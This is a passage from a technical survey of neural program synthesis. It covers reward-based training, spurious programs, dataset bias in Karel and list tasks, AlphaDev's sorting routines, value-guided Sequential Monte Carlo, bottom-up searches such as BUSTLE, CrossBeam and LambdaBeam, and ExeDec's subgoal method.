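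They then changed the goal to getting at least one correct program among C programs drawn from the set. If wrong programs hold a share w of the probability, the chance of drawing at least one correct program is 1 − wᶜ. With w = 0.4, this chance is 0.6 for one draw and 0.94 for three. The new goal encourages the network to keep several different candidates. The last version in the table also favors programs that finish in fewer steps.

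| Training objective | Trained on about 1 million programs | Trained on 10,000 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 71.91% | 12.58% |
| Expected reward, random draws | 68.39% | 0% |
| Expected reward, beam search | 75.72% | 25.28% |
| At least one success among several | 76.20% | 23.72% |
| The same, favoring fast programs | 77.12% | 24.24% |

With little data, networks rewarded for any working program were twice as accurate as those trained only by imitation. The zero in the second row shows how fragile the method can be. Wrong programs get no reward, so a network that rarely writes a working program has little to learn from. If one program in a thousand works, a batch of 100 random draws has less than a 10% chance of containing a working one. All the reward-trained networks in the table were first trained by imitation, and Bunel and colleagues couldn't get good results without that step.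 Ellis and colleagues also start with imitation, then train a policy and value function together.

The gains also shrink when the synthesizer can check many candidates. The best reward-trained network had a correct program among its 50 most probable ones for 85.38% of tasks, compared with 86.37% for the imitation-trained network. The network trained on plain expected reward with beam search did worse, at 83.49%. Its candidates were often the same program with pointless additions, such as a left turn followed by a right turn.

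### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Some programs fit the examples only by accident, and rewarding these spurious programs teaches the model to choose the wrong operations. For example, taking the fourth letter from the end abbreviates "Yann" correctly only because the name has four letters. `ZipWith (*) x0 x0`, by contrast, squares the elements of any list, so it should be rewarded.

In *From Language to Programs*, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) studied spurious programs using tasks that state the intended meaning in English. Each task gives a few instructions and the scenes before and after someone follows them, but no program. One instruction is to move the man in the yellow hat to the left of the woman in blue. A correct program finds the two people by the yellow hat and the blue shirt, while a spurious one moves whoever has a red shirt to position 1, which happens to produce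 the same scene. On average, they found at least 1,600 programs per task that led to the right final scene, nearly all of them spurious.

Reward-based training can get stuck on such programs. Short programs are more likely to turn up by chance. If every step has ten options, a random policy writes a particular two-step program 100 times as often as a particular four-step one. The model finds the short spurious program first, and training then makes that program more probable, so the model finds it even more often. Even when the search finds both the two-step spurious program and the four-step correct one, standard training weights each by its current probability, so the spurious program gets about 99% of the update.

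Guu and colleagues changed both the search and the update. Their beam search sometimes fills a place with a random candidate instead of the most probable one. Their update raises each successful program's weight q to a power β between 0 and 1 and then rescales the results:

q_β(z) = q(z)^β / Σ q(z′)^β

For two programs with weights of 0.99 and 0.01, β = 1 leaves the weights unchanged, β = 0.5 changes them to about 0.91 and 0.09, and β = 0 makes them equal. Equal weights don't identify the correct program in any single task, but over many tasks the correct programs repeatedly use the same operation for "yellow hat", while the spurious ones follow no consistent pattern.

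On the hardest of three types of scene, the combined method reached 46.2% accuracy after five instructions, compared with 33.9% for REINFORCE and 32.5% for ordinary beam search with standard weights. On another type it did no better than REINFORCE, and no single value of β was best for all three types.

Execution states also helped. Guu and colleagues compared a model that received the last four program tokens with one that received the values computed so far. On the hardest scenes, using the values raised accuracy from 33.5% to 43.1%. They suggest this is because a program may select the right person for the wrong reason, and a model that receives only the person can still learn the remaining steps correctly. Of the other two types of scene, accuracy rose by less on one and fell slightly on the other.

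A programming-by-example system has no English description of the intended program, so it depends on further examples, such as the sixth pair of grids that Bunel and colleagues use in their reward.

### What random training data leaves out

RobustFill's success on real spreadsheet tasks suggests that a network can learn what operations do from random programs and strings. But the network can also learn patterns specific to the generator that produced them, and testing it on data from the same generator won't show whether it relies on those patterns.

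Bunel and colleagues added a small network that reads only the program text and learns to reject tokens that would break the grammar. With 10,000 training programs, it raised accuracy from 12.58% to 17.02%, while a hand-written grammar checker lowered it to 9.81%. The learned checker wrongly rejected some valid tokens, mostly ones that were rare in the training programs, because it had learned which programs the generator tends to produce as well as which ones are legal.

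Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*, tested how much such habits matter. They trained Bunel and colleagues' network by imitation and got 73.52% accuracy on the original Karel test set. Then they kept the test programs and changed only the grids. They drew the grid's size, the share of cells with walls, the share with markers and the number of markers per cell from uniform distributions, and made sure each program's five grids together covered all its branches. Accuracy fell to 27.9%. On one set of grids in which most cells held eight or nine markers, it was 0.04%.

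Changing the programs had similar effects. The network solved 0.64% of tasks that needed nested while-loops, which were rare in the training data. It also failed on much easier programs, which had only actions and no loops or branches.

| Action-only programs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the original test set | 99.24% |
| New, 8 actions | 73.06% |
| New, 3 actions | 44.24% |
| New, 1 action | 16.00% |

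Accuracy was lowest on the shortest programs, which should be the easiest. Shin and colleagues traced this partly to the original generator, which had kept only programs with at least two actions and at least one `move`. A single left turn was therefore unlike any program in the training data. Adding 20,000 action-only programs of each length from 1 to 20 raised accuracy on single-action programs to only 20%, so other differences must also have contributed.

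Their remedy is to make chosen features of the data more uniform by discarding some samples. If 80% of random grids have few markers and 20% have many, keeping a quarter of the former and all of the latter balances them. In general, the generator keeps a sample whose feature has value x with probability

(min P + ε) / (P(x) + ε)

P(x) is how often the value occurs, min P is the frequency of the rarest value, and ε is a small number that keeps the process from discarding nearly everything. A network trained on more uniform grids scored 57% to 80% on 12 test sets with unusual grids, including the one on which the original network scored 0.04%.

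The benefit for real tasks was less clear. On 36 exercises from programming courses, the original network solved 4 and the one trained on uniform grids solved 7. The exercises came with fewer than five examples, often only one, while both networks had always trained with five. When Shin and colleagues varied the number of examples in training, the networks solved 12 and 11 respectively. Matching the number of examples mattered more than balancing the grids. The grids in these exercises already resembled the original training data.

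*Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis* (Suh and Timen, 2020) repeated the Karel tests. Shin and colleagues hadn't released their 12 sets of grids, so Suh and Timen rebuilt them from the description. The original network averaged 29.61% on the rebuilt sets, well above the 10.68% that Shin and colleagues had reported. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but large in both studies. Broader training also lowered accuracy on the original test set, where the network trained on uniform grids scored 60.68%, compared with 73.44% for the original.

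Suh and Timen found the same weakness in PCCoder, so giving a model the intermediate values doesn't prevent it. They trained one version on the usual inputs and another on inputs generated by a method from *Data Generation for Neural Programming by Example* (2019), which produces small numbers more often. They trained a third version adversarially. They used an evolutionary search to find ranges of numbers and list lengths on which PCCoder did badly, added tasks from those ranges to the training data, and repeated the process 20 times. The table gives the share of five-statement tasks each version solved.

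| Test inputs | Trained on usual inputs | Trained on smaller numbers | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual inputs | 94.6% | 51.8% | 94.0% |
| Smaller numbers | 18.8% | 97.4% | 89.0% |
| Only numbers from 1 to 10 | 60.4% | 44.0% | 70.0% |

These tests accept any program that fits the examples, so the low scores can't come from marking valid alternatives wrong. The last row matters most for users because, as Suh and Timen noticed, the few examples people had written for this language mostly used small positive numbers.

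In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) generated about seven million arithmetic programs with up to six operations and trained small Transformers to write them from 1,000 input-output pairs. They measured how far each test program was from the training programs in behavior, using the shape of its graph, and in code structure. Accuracy was 13.1% on both familiar and unfamiliar graphs, but it fell from 18.8% on familiar code structures to 13.0% on unfamiliar ones.

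The choice of training programs again involved a trade-off. A model trained on programs with widely varied behavior solved 30.5% of test tasks of the same kind but only about 10% of others. A model trained on programs that varied in both behavior and structure solved about 19% of the tasks in every test set. These models wrote the whole program in one attempt, without running any part of it or reasoning first, so the results may not apply to systems that run partial programs or reason before writing.

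### AlphaDev: learning without example programs

When the goal is a program better than any known one, a model has no examples to imitate. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a DeepMind system that learns entirely from the results of its own programs. It writes assembly code, the basic instructions a processor carries out, for short routines such as sorting three numbers.

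The state AlphaDev receives consists of the instructions written so far and the contents of the processor's registers and memory after running them on a set of test inputs. An action appends one instruction, such as one that copies a number from memory to a register. Hand-written rules remove illegal instructions and some redundant choices. The reward combines correctness on the test inputs with speed, which AlphaDev either approximates by the number of instructions or measures on real machines.

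AlphaDev is based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for games such as chess and Go. Its network predicts which instruction to add and how much reward the program will eventually earn. Before each choice, a tree search explores possible continuations, at first following the network's preferred instructions and then shifting towards those with higher estimated reward. Training then teaches the network to predict the instructions that the search tried most. These instructions serve as training examples in place of the sampled programs used in imitation learning. A separate output predicts running time, so AlphaDev had to time less than 0.002% of the programs it generated.

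The table compares program lengths when AlphaDev optimized for length. A fixed routine sorts exactly the given number of elements, while a variable one also handles shorter lists and so needs branches.

| Routine | Best human version, instructions | AlphaDev, instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 3 elements | 18 | 17 |
| Fixed, 4 elements | 28 | 28 |
| Fixed, 5 elements | 46 | 42 |
| Variable, up to 3 | 33 | 21 |
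| Variable, up to 4 | 66 | 37 |
| Variable, up to 5 | 115 | 63 |

Part of the standard three-element routine computes min(A, B, C). An earlier comparison has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so computing min(A, B) gives the same result and saves one of the instructions. A brute-force check, which used shortcuts to cover about 10³² possibilities, proved that no routine of this kind can have fewer than 17 instructions.

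Shorter code isn't always faster when it contains branches. When AlphaDev optimized the variable routines for measured time instead of length, they ran about 4% to 6% faster than the human versions. Engineers translated the fixed routines into C++ and added them to a standard library. This made sorting up to 70% faster for five elements and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 elements.

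Some of these results didn't require learning. Mankowitz and colleagues also tried a search that makes random changes to a program and usually keeps the improvements. It failed to find the best fixed routines when it started from nothing, but it matched AlphaDev on all three, with less computation, when it started from a nearly optimal human routine. Even with that head start, it did worse than AlphaDev on the variable routines.

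*Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) presents a plain C++ version of the three-element routine. It compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, but finished a benchmark about 4% sooner in a single run with one compiler. Later work has used AlphaDev's routines inside larger sorting algorithms (*Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks*, 2025) and used reinforcement learning to choose step sizes for Shellsort, an older algorithm (*A New Gap Sequence for Shellsort*, 2026).

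AlphaDev avoids two difficulties of programming by example. Its tests for the three-element routine cover every unsorted order, so an incorrect program is unlikely to pass them all. It also trains separately for each routine, for up to two days on specialized hardware, so it doesn't have to generalize from random tasks to a user's task. A spreadsheet user who gives four examples and expects an answer within a second needs a model already trained to choose operations for new tasks.

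## Searching over partial programs

Even a well-trained policy sometimes ranks the wrong operation first, and a synthesizer that follows only the top choice can't undo the mistake. A search keeps several partial programs and must choose which to extend. Ellis and colleagues trained a second network, the value function, for this choice. It scores each partial program after the policy has extended it and an interpreter has run it.

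### Learning which partial programs will succeed

With a reward R of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the value of a state s is the policy's chance of success from there:

v(s) = E[R | s] = P(the policy reaches a solution from s)

Here s stands for the computed values together with the specification. Once imitation training is done, Ellis and colleagues let the policy attempt new tasks by itself, and after each attempt they adjust both networks to increase

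R Σₜ log v(sₜ) + (1 − R) Σₜ log(1 − v(sₜ)) + R Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

After a success, R is 1 and the middle term is zero, so training raises the value of every state on the way to the solution and the probability of every action taken. After a failure, only the middle term remains, so training lowers the values of the states visited and does not change the policy.

A failed attempt lowers the value estimates for all its states, including those before the mistake, but the estimates average over many attempts. Suppose the policy reaches the squared list [25, 9, 16] ten times and solves the task in nine of those attempts. If v is the estimated value of that state, the attempts contribute 9 log v + log(1 − v), which is largest at v = 0.9. The value function therefore estimates how often this policy succeeds from a given state, without anyone having to label partial programs as good or bad.

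### One round of Sequential Monte Carlo

Ellis and colleagues search with Sequential Monte Carlo, which maintains a population of candidates. In each round, it extends every candidate with an action drawn at random from the policy, weights the results by the value function, and draws a new population in proportion to the weights.

The table uses invented values to show one round with four candidates on the list task. All four start from x0 = [5, 3, -4], and the target is [9, 16, 25].

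| Action drawn | Result | Value | Share of total weight | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sort | [-4, 3, 5] | 0.4 | 22% | 0.9 |
| sort | [-4, 3, 5] | 0.4 | 22% | 0.9 |
| square | [25, 9, 16] | 0.9 | 50% | 2.0 |
| double | [10, 6, -8] | 0.1 | 6% | 0.2 |

The values add up to 1.8, so the squared list has a share of 0.9/1.8, or one half. A typical draw of four gives two copies of the squared list, two of the sorted list and none of the doubled one. In the next round the policy may extend the two copies of the squared list differently, and if it sorts one of them, the task is solved. The weights don't need to include the policy's probabilities, because actions with higher probability are already sampled more often.

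The draw can also miss the squared list all four times, with a probability of 0.5⁴, or 1 in 16. Ellis and colleagues therefore rerun the whole search with twice as many candidates, and keep doubling the number until they reach the two-minute time limit.

### Beam search, A* and tree search

The same two networks can guide other searches. Beam search, given the same scores, always keeps the same candidates, so repeating it with the same width adds nothing. A*, a classic method for finding cheap paths, keeps all its unexplored candidates in a queue and next extends the one with the smallest total

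−log π(actions so far) − log v(state)

If the policy gives squaring a probability of 0.3 and sorting 0.5, the totals are 1.31 for the squared list and 1.61 for the sorted one. A* extends the squared list first but keeps the sorted list in the queue in case the squared list doesn't lead to a solution. Ellis and colleagues also mention Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaDev uses to explore continuations before each choice, but they didn't test it.

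"Write, Execute, Assess" gives two reasons for choosing Sequential Monte Carlo. It is random, so each new run can try different programs. A graphics processor can also evaluate all its candidates in one batch, whereas A* works through them one at a time. A* was impractical for the paper's graphics tasks because each step offers about 1.3 million possible actions.

### Programs that draw shapes

In the graphics tasks, the specification is a picture, and the program must draw it by adding and subtracting simple shapes. A flat wrench, for example, is a circle with a rotated rectangle cut out and another rectangle added as a handle. The two-dimensional language has circles and rectangles on a 16 × 16 grid, and the three-dimensional one has spheres, cubes and cylinders on an 8 × 8 × 8 grid. The interpreter draws each partial program on a separate canvas, and the networks receive these canvases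 and the target.

Ellis and colleagues trained on random scenes of up to 13 objects and tested on larger ones. They counted a program as successful if its drawing and the target overlapped in at least 90% of the area (or volume) the two covered together.

| | Two dimensions | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in test scenes | up to 30 | up to 20 |
| Longest successful program, full system | 29 lines | 21 lines |
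| Longest successful program, best reduced version | 19 lines | 11 lines |

Each reduced version lacks the value function, Sequential Monte Carlo or the interpreter. These results are the longest successful programs from a test of 30 scenes, so they show how long a program the system can produce rather than how often it succeeds.

The full combination of execution, value function and Sequential Monte Carlo has a clear advantage, but the contribution of the interpreter alone is less clear. With enough time, the version without the interpreter became competitive with the other reduced versions. It processes the target picture once and then writes the whole program, while the others have to run a large image network after every step. Access to the canvases improves each candidate, but the system can try fewer candidates in the same time.

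### Letting unfinished string expressions run

In the version of RobustFill's language that Ellis and colleagues redesigned for partial execution, each argument is a separate action, so `GetSpan` becomes six actions, `Span1` to `Span6`. For every example, the networks receive the input and the desired output together with three kinds of intermediate result:

- The committed string is the output of the expressions finished so far.
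- The scratch string is the partial result of the current expression.
- Masks mark the characters that the current operation could still apply to.

One test task turns "3/16/1997" into "date: 16 mo: 3 year: 1997". The table shows the steps that add the day and omits an unnecessary replacement of the slashes.

| Action | Scratch string | Committed string |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | empty | "date: " |
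| `GetToken1(Number)` | no result yet, but the mask marks 3, 16 and 1997 | "date: " |
| `GetToken2(1)` | "16" | "date: " |
| `Commit` | empty | "date: 16" |

The positions count from 0, so `GetToken2(1)` picks the second number. These small steps make programs longer. Writing "date: " alone takes 12 actions, because each of its six characters needs a `Const` and a `Commit`. The training programs had at most 30 actions and about eight on average, yet the system regularly found programs of 40 or more actions in the tests.

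An existing set of string tasks was too easy, so Ellis and colleagues made 87 harder ones from 34 templates, involving addresses, dates, names and movie reviews. Sequential Monte Carlo solved the most tasks. It expanded about a tenth as many partial programs as the earlier approaches and took less time. Beam search did better with the value function than without it. The next table shows what the best program from each method returned on a new row of the date task.

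| Method | Output for "12/8/2019" |
|---|---|
| Sequential Monte Carlo | date: 8 mo: 12 year: 2019 |
| Beam search with value function | date: 8 mo: 12 year:2019 |
| Beam search without value function | date: 8 mo: 12 year: |
| Samples from the policy alone | date: 8 mo: 1282019 |
| RobustFill | date:12/8/2019 |

The first four methods use the same policy, so the differences between them come from the search. RobustFill's poor result is harder to interpret because the copy tested was trained on far less data than the policy. Ellis and colleagues report training their policy on 24,000 batches of 4,000 samples (96 million) in imitation training alone, and their copy of RobustFill on 50,000 batches of 32 (1.6 million). Devlin and colleagues had trained the original on 256 million programs.

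### Bottom-up search

In Sequential Monte Carlo, a useful piece of one candidate isn't available to the others. A bottom-up search puts all the values it computes into one shared store. *Herb.jl* (2025), which presents a library of synthesis methods, describes bottom-up search as starting from complete programs and combining them into bigger ones. The simplest version goes through programs in order of size. On the list task, it begins with x0, applies every operation to it, then to the results, and stops when a value matches the target.

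Many of these programs do the same thing, and the search needs only one of each kind. Ameen and Lelis (2023), in *Program Synthesis with Best-First Bottom-Up Search*, call two programs P and Q observationally equivalent if they produce the same outputs on the given inputs:

P(Iᵢ) = Q(Iᵢ) for every example i

If the only example input is [5, 3, -4], sorting and reversing both give [-4, 3, 5], so the search keeps one and drops the other. Adding the input [0, 1, 2] separates them, because sorting leaves it unchanged and reversing gives [2, 1, 0]. `ZipWith (*) x0 x0` and `Map (**2) x0` both square each element, so they remain equivalent however many examples the user adds.

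The savings from dropping duplicates multiply when programs are combined. If ten programs produce one value and ten others produce a second, there are 100 ways to combine a program from each group with a given operation, and the search runs only one. Dropping duplicates can't make the search miss a consistent solution, because replacing a dropped piece with its equivalent doesn't change a larger program's results on the examples.

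A bottom-up search that keeps only one of several pieces with the same outputs on the examples can miss the right program. In the task that shortens "Yann LeCunn" to "Y LeCunn", the first letter of the first name is also its fourth letter from the end in all three examples. The search keeps whichever piece it builds first, and if that piece counts from the end, the program fails on "Yoshua Bengio".

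### BUSTLE: postponing unpromising values

Even without duplicates, the number of programs grows exponentially with size. *BUSTLE* (Odena, Shi and colleagues, 2020) uses a neural network to choose which values the search uses first. Its string language includes arithmetic and conditions, and a program doesn't have to build its output from left to right, so the search can't reject a value just because it isn't part of the output.

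The network estimates the probability that a value belongs to a solution. It reads a list of properties rather than the strings themselves. One property is whether the output contains the input. For the pairs "butter" and "butterfly", "abc" and "abc_", and "xyz" and "XYZ_", the answer is yes, yes and no, which BUSTLE records as "mixed". If the property ignores capital letters, the answer is yes for all three. BUSTLE then changes the size w of the value's program to

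w′ = w + 5 − δ

where δ runs from 0, for a probability below 0.1, to 5, for one above 0.6. A three-part program whose value looks useless has to wait as long as a program with eight parts. The search will still use it eventually, so a wrong prediction costs time but doesn't rule out a solution.

BUSTLE solved 31 of 38 hand-written tasks within 30 seconds. Predicting the useful operations once before the search, as DeepCoder does, solved some tasks sooner than a search without a network but did not solve more in total. On 89 tasks from SyGuS, a program synthesis competition, hand-written rules for ranking strings did slightly better than the network, and using both did best.

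### Bee Search and the cost of rounding

BUSTLE's formula treats probabilities of 0.61 and 0.99 alike, and the search handles only whole-number sizes. Ameen and Lelis show how wasteful such rounding can be. In their example, a language can only join the numbers 1 to 1,000 as text, and the task is to write 1000 three times in a row. A program's cost is the sum of −log₂ p over its parts, where p is the probability of each part, so more probable programs have lower costs. The model gives 1000 a slightly higher probability than the other numbers, so the solution has the lowest cost of any program that joins three numbers, at 58.02. The highest cost is 58.47.

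An algorithm that rounds costs to whole numbers assigns the same cost to all of these roughly two billion programs. Probe, an earlier system that rounds this way, evaluates about a billion programs before it finds the solution. Bee Search, Ameen and Lelis's algorithm, searches in order of exact cost and evaluates about a million. It works out the next-lowest combination of costs before it builds any programs, so it never creates one with a higher cost than the solution.

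The gain was smaller on real tasks. Ameen and Lelis gave each system two hours for each of 205 string tasks. The large language has many more constants to choose from.

| Tasks solved | Small language | Large language |
|---|---|---|
| BUSTLE | 180 | 117 |
| Bee Search with BUSTLE's cost function | 182 | 123 |
| Bee Search with a new cost function | 184 | 132 |

With the same cost function, exact ordering solves only two more tasks in the small language and six more in the large one. The new cost function, which relies more on the network's prediction and less on program size, solves another two in the small language and another nine in the large one.

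### CrossBeam: choosing what to combine

BUSTLE's network evaluates one value at a time, and the search then tries every combination. *CrossBeam* (Shi, Dai and colleagues, 2022) has the network choose which values to combine, based on all the values found so far. A value that looks useless alone may become useful once the search has found something to combine it with.

CrossBeam's store begins with the inputs and constants. The search cycles through the operations of the language. For each operation, the network proposes ten lists of arguments from the store. The interpreter runs the operation on each list and adds any new values to the store. The search ends when a new value equals the desired output.

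To choose arguments, the network turns each stored value Vᵢ into a vector Eᵢ, which combines its properties with the size of its program. It summarizes the whole store by max-pooling these vectors, the method RobustFill uses to combine examples. An LSTM starts from this summary, the examples and the current operation, and picks one argument at a time with probability

p(Vᵢ) = exp(h · Eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(h · Eⱼ)

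where h is the LSTM's current output. With 1,000 stored values and an operation that takes three arguments, there are a billion possible lists. The network can produce one by scoring 1,000 values three times.

A plain beam search for arguments can get stuck. If all ten argument lists produce values already in the store, nothing changes, and the network proposes the same ten lists next time. CrossBeam therefore draws lists at random without repetition, up to 100 per operation, until it has ten new values.

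### Training CrossBeam on its own searches

Shi and colleagues run the search during training, so the network learns from the kind of store it will have after training. The list task can illustrate this, although their experiments used other languages. The known solution squares x0 and then sorts the result.

1. The store contains only [5, 3, -4], and the search comes to `Sort` first. Sorting adds [-4, 3, 5], which the known solution doesn't need.
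2. The search comes to squaring, the first step of the known solution. Training records the current store, with [5, 3, -4] as the right argument. The network proposes both lists, which adds [25, 9, 16] and [16, 9, 25].
3. The search returns to `Sort`. The store now has four values, and training records [25, 9, 16] as the right argument.

If the network fails to propose the right arguments at some step, the training program adds the correct value to the store anyway. The loss is the average of −log p(right arguments) over the recorded steps. The network thus learns to find the useful values in a store that also contains the results of its own mistakes. The known solution is enough to guide this training, because a wrong step never removes a value that the solution needs.

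To test this, Shi and colleagues trained a version of CrossBeam on stores filled by random choices. It did worse than the full system but still better than BUSTLE at 50,000 candidates, so training on its own searches explains only part of CrossBeam's lead.

### Fewer candidates, but not less time

The string tests used BUSTLE's 127 tasks, and any program consistent with the examples counted as a solution. BUSTLE ran with both its network and its hand-written rules, and the CrossBeam figures are averages over five runs.

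| Tasks solved | 50,000 candidates | 1 million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| BUSTLE | 59 | 94 |
| CrossBeam | 95.4 | 104.6 |

CrossBeam solved 62% more tasks with the smaller candidate budget and 11% more with the larger one. The comparison changes under a time limit, because CrossBeam is written in Python and BUSTLE in Java, which is faster. Shi and colleagues estimated the difference by writing the plain bottom-up search in both languages. The Python version needed 30 seconds to solve as many tasks as the Java version solved in 3.4 seconds.

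| System | Time limit | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Plain search, Python | 30 seconds | 74 |
| CrossBeam, Python | 30 seconds | 91.8 |
| Plain search, Java | 3.4 seconds | 74 |
| BUSTLE, Java | 3.4 seconds | 101 |
| Plain search, Java | 30 seconds | 91 |
| BUSTLE, Java | 30 seconds | 112 |

Even after this adjustment, BUSTLE solves about nine more tasks. The adjustment is rough, because the plain search doesn't run a network and CrossBeam could run faster if it batched its predictions. For string operations, which run almost instantly, a fast search with a small network is still hard to beat.

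The advantage was clearer in logic programming, where the task is to write a program that defines a relation between numbers, such as 3x = y, given a table of true and false cases for the numbers 0 to 9. Each system had 30 seconds per task. CrossBeam solved nearly all random tasks up to size 16 and more than half up to size 19, while every other method had fallen to 0% by size 13. CrossBeam also solved 28 of 30 hand-written relations, compared with 23 for plain bottom-up search and at most 18 each for Metagol and Popper, two specialized logic systems. Shi and colleagues were surprised that bottom-up search, which uses no neural network, could beat both specialized systems just by removing observationally equivalent programs.

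### LambdaBeam: functions without a value

CrossBeam can store only expressions that have a value, and a small function such as "add 1" has no value until it receives an argument. DeepCoder's language avoids this problem by supplying a fixed set of such functions. *LambdaBeam* (Shi, Dai and colleagues, 2023) extends CrossBeam so that it can build its own functions.

LambdaBeam describes a new function by running it on 16 fixed sets of arguments and recording how often various properties hold for the results. It also compares the results with the desired output, although nobody knows yet which arguments the function will receive in the final program. LambdaBeam can combine v + 1 and v − 1 into either (v + 1) × (v − 1), with one variable, or (v₁ + 1) × (v₂ − 1), with two. Both are complete functions that the interpreter can run.

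LambdaBeam solved an average of 67.2 out of 100 hand-written list tasks with a ten-minute limit. This was 24% more than the next best system, a symbolic synthesizer called λ². LambdaBeam also beat a version of RobustFill and a language model with 62 billion parameters. The language model often produced programs that passed the given examples but failed on held-out ones. On random tasks, many of these programs were chains of if-statements that listed the examples.

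### Can a search recover from an early mistake?

The CrossBeam paper criticizes synthesizers that write programs from left to right, including those of Ellis and colleagues and of Chen, Liu and Song. If the right program is f(A, B) and the search makes a mistake in A, "that search branch will never recover". A bottom-up search can look for A and B separately.

This is true of a single branch in many languages, but these systems search with many. Suppose that each try at A succeeds with probability 0.2, and the same goes for B. One complete attempt succeeds with probability 0.04, and at least one of 25 independent attempts does with probability

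1 − 0.96²⁵ ≈ 0.64

A bottom-up search that makes 25 tries at A and 25 at B finds both with probability

(1 − 0.8²⁵)² ≈ 0.99

and then only has to combine them. So bottom-up search does have an advantage, because it can join a good A from one try with a good B from another.

But Sequential Monte Carlo can get the same benefit from its value function. If the function always recognizes a correct A, the search tries A 25 times, replaces all the failures with copies of a success, and tries B 25 times. Its chance of success is also 0.99. The difference between the two approaches depends on how accurately the value function can score A before B exists. This is easy when A has to produce the beginning of a string, as in RobustFill's language, and much harder when A produces a list that later operations will rearrange.

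In DeepCoder's language, earlier values stay available, so even a single branch can recover from a mistake if it has enough steps left. The string and logic experiments didn't include PCCoder or Ellis and colleagues' system, so they don't test the criticism directly.

Bottom-up searches can also go wrong. CrossBeam's network reads the whole store, so a store full of unhelpful values can lead to more bad choices. LambdaBeam solved more tasks when it discarded everything and restarted at regular intervals. The best interval was 6 seconds for hand-written tasks and 30 seconds for random ones. Shi and colleagues suggest that the hand-written tasks differ more from the training data, so early mistakes are more likely to cause further ones.

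### Presynthesis: ruling out programs in advance

All these searches still have to run many programs. A search can rule out whole groups of programs at once by reasoning about rough descriptions of values, as Concord does with the lengths of lists. More detailed descriptions rule out more programs but take longer to compute. *Presynthesis* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does most of this computation once for each language, before any task is given. Its system, Foresighter, uses hand-written rules about the operations and no neural network.

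They illustrate it with programs that change a four-digit binary number in two steps. Each step either adds 1 or 2, or shifts the digits left by one or two places, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 programs. The first example turns 0001 into 0110. If the search tracks only the last digit of each number, 12 of the 16 programs could still be right. If it tracks the last two digits, only two remain:

- Shift left by two places, then add 2.
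- Add 2, then shift left by one place.

A second example, which turns 0010 into 1010, rules out the second program, because it gives 1000.

When descriptions are more detailed, a search working forward from the input also builds many that never lead to the target. Foresighter maps all descriptions in advance and records which inputs can lead to each one. For instance, a number can end in 01 after one step only if the input ended in 00 or 11. Given a task, Foresighter works backward from the target and skips every description that the user's input can't reach. With the input 0001, it never looks for a first step that produces a number ending in 01.

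The main test used 3,817 tasks of writing SQL database queries, with 17 examples each and a ten-minute limit. Foresighter solved 2,604, 15% more than the best earlier system, Cubes. Preparing the map and its notes took about 12 hours and 68 gigabytes of disk space, so Dong and colleagues expect such a synthesizer to run on a server.

The preparation mostly makes the search faster. Without it, the method solved 2,587 tasks, only 17 fewer, but took 9.3 seconds on a typical task instead of 0.01. On 108 string tasks, each version solved 90, in an average of 3.9 seconds without preparation and 0.09 seconds with it. More than half of the 1,213 unsolved SQL tasks needed features that Foresighter's language lacks, and most of the others ran out of time.

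Once Foresighter has narrowed down the programs, any search that follows a grammar can be used on those that remain. The search could use a neural policy, but Dong and colleagues use a plain bottom-up search that removes observationally equivalent programs.

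## ExeDec: predicting the next state before the code

PCCoder and the execution-guided Karel system predict the next operation directly from the current values and the target. In ExeDec, short for "execution decomposition", one model first predicts the values that the next operation should produce, and a second model then writes code to produce them. Shi and colleagues, who designed ExeDec, compare this to a programmer who thinks about what the next block of code should produce before writing it.

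The predicted values are called subgoals, and each example has one. On the earlier list task, with the input [5, 3, -4] and the target [9, 16, 25], a good first subgoal is [25, 9, 16]. The second model then only has to find the operation that turns [5, 3, -4] into [25, 9, 16], which is a much smaller programming-by-example task than the original.

### The algorithm

ExeDec builds a program from subprograms. In the string language, a subprogram is one of the expressions that `Concat` joins, and in the list language it is one line. ExeDec keeps a specification with an input Iᵢ and an output Oᵢ for each example i. It starts with the user's examples and repeats these steps:

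1. The subgoal model reads the specification and predicts a subgoal Sᵢ for every example.
2. The synthesizer model reads the inputs and the subgoals, but not the final outputs, and writes one subprogram.
3. An interpreter runs the subprogram on every example and returns the results Eᵢ.
4. If Eᵢ = Oᵢ for every example, ExeDec combines the subprograms into a complete program and stops.
5. Otherwise, ExeDec updates the specification to describe the remaining work and goes back to the first step.

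One of the paper's examples has four input-output pairs. The table follows two of them, in which "TURING, Alan" becomes "Alan.Turing" and "Hopper Grace" becomes "Grace.Hopper".

| Step | Subgoals | Subprogram | Remaining output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Alan", "Grace" | `GetFrom(' ')` | ".Turing", ".Hopper" |
| 2 | ".", "." | `Const('.')` | "Turing", "Hopper" |
| 3 | "Turing", "Hopper" | `Compose(ToCase(PROPER), GetToken(WORD, 1))` | none |

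`GetFrom(' ')` copies everything after the space. `Compose` applies one function to the result of another, so the last expression takes the first word and capitalizes only its first letter. Its results match all the remaining output, so ExeDec stops.

A single expression has to produce the subgoals for all the examples. "Alan" and "Grace." are both correct beginnings of their outputs, but no single expression produces both, because "Hopper Grace" has no full stop to copy. The subgoal model therefore generates the subgoals for all the examples as one sequence, so that each can depend on those before it.

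The update in step 5 uses the interpreter's results, not the subgoals. Suppose the subgoal model had predicted "Alam" instead of "Alan". If the synthesizer still produced `GetFrom(' ')`, the result would be "Alan" and the remaining output ".Turing", so the error would not affect later steps.

### Two ways to update the specification

Shi and colleagues wrote a separate update rule for each language. For strings, the rule is

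(Iᵢ, Oᵢ) → (Iᵢ, Oᵢ without the prefix Eᵢ)

and for lists it is

(Iᵢ, Oᵢ) → (Iᵢ ∪ Eᵢ, Oᵢ)

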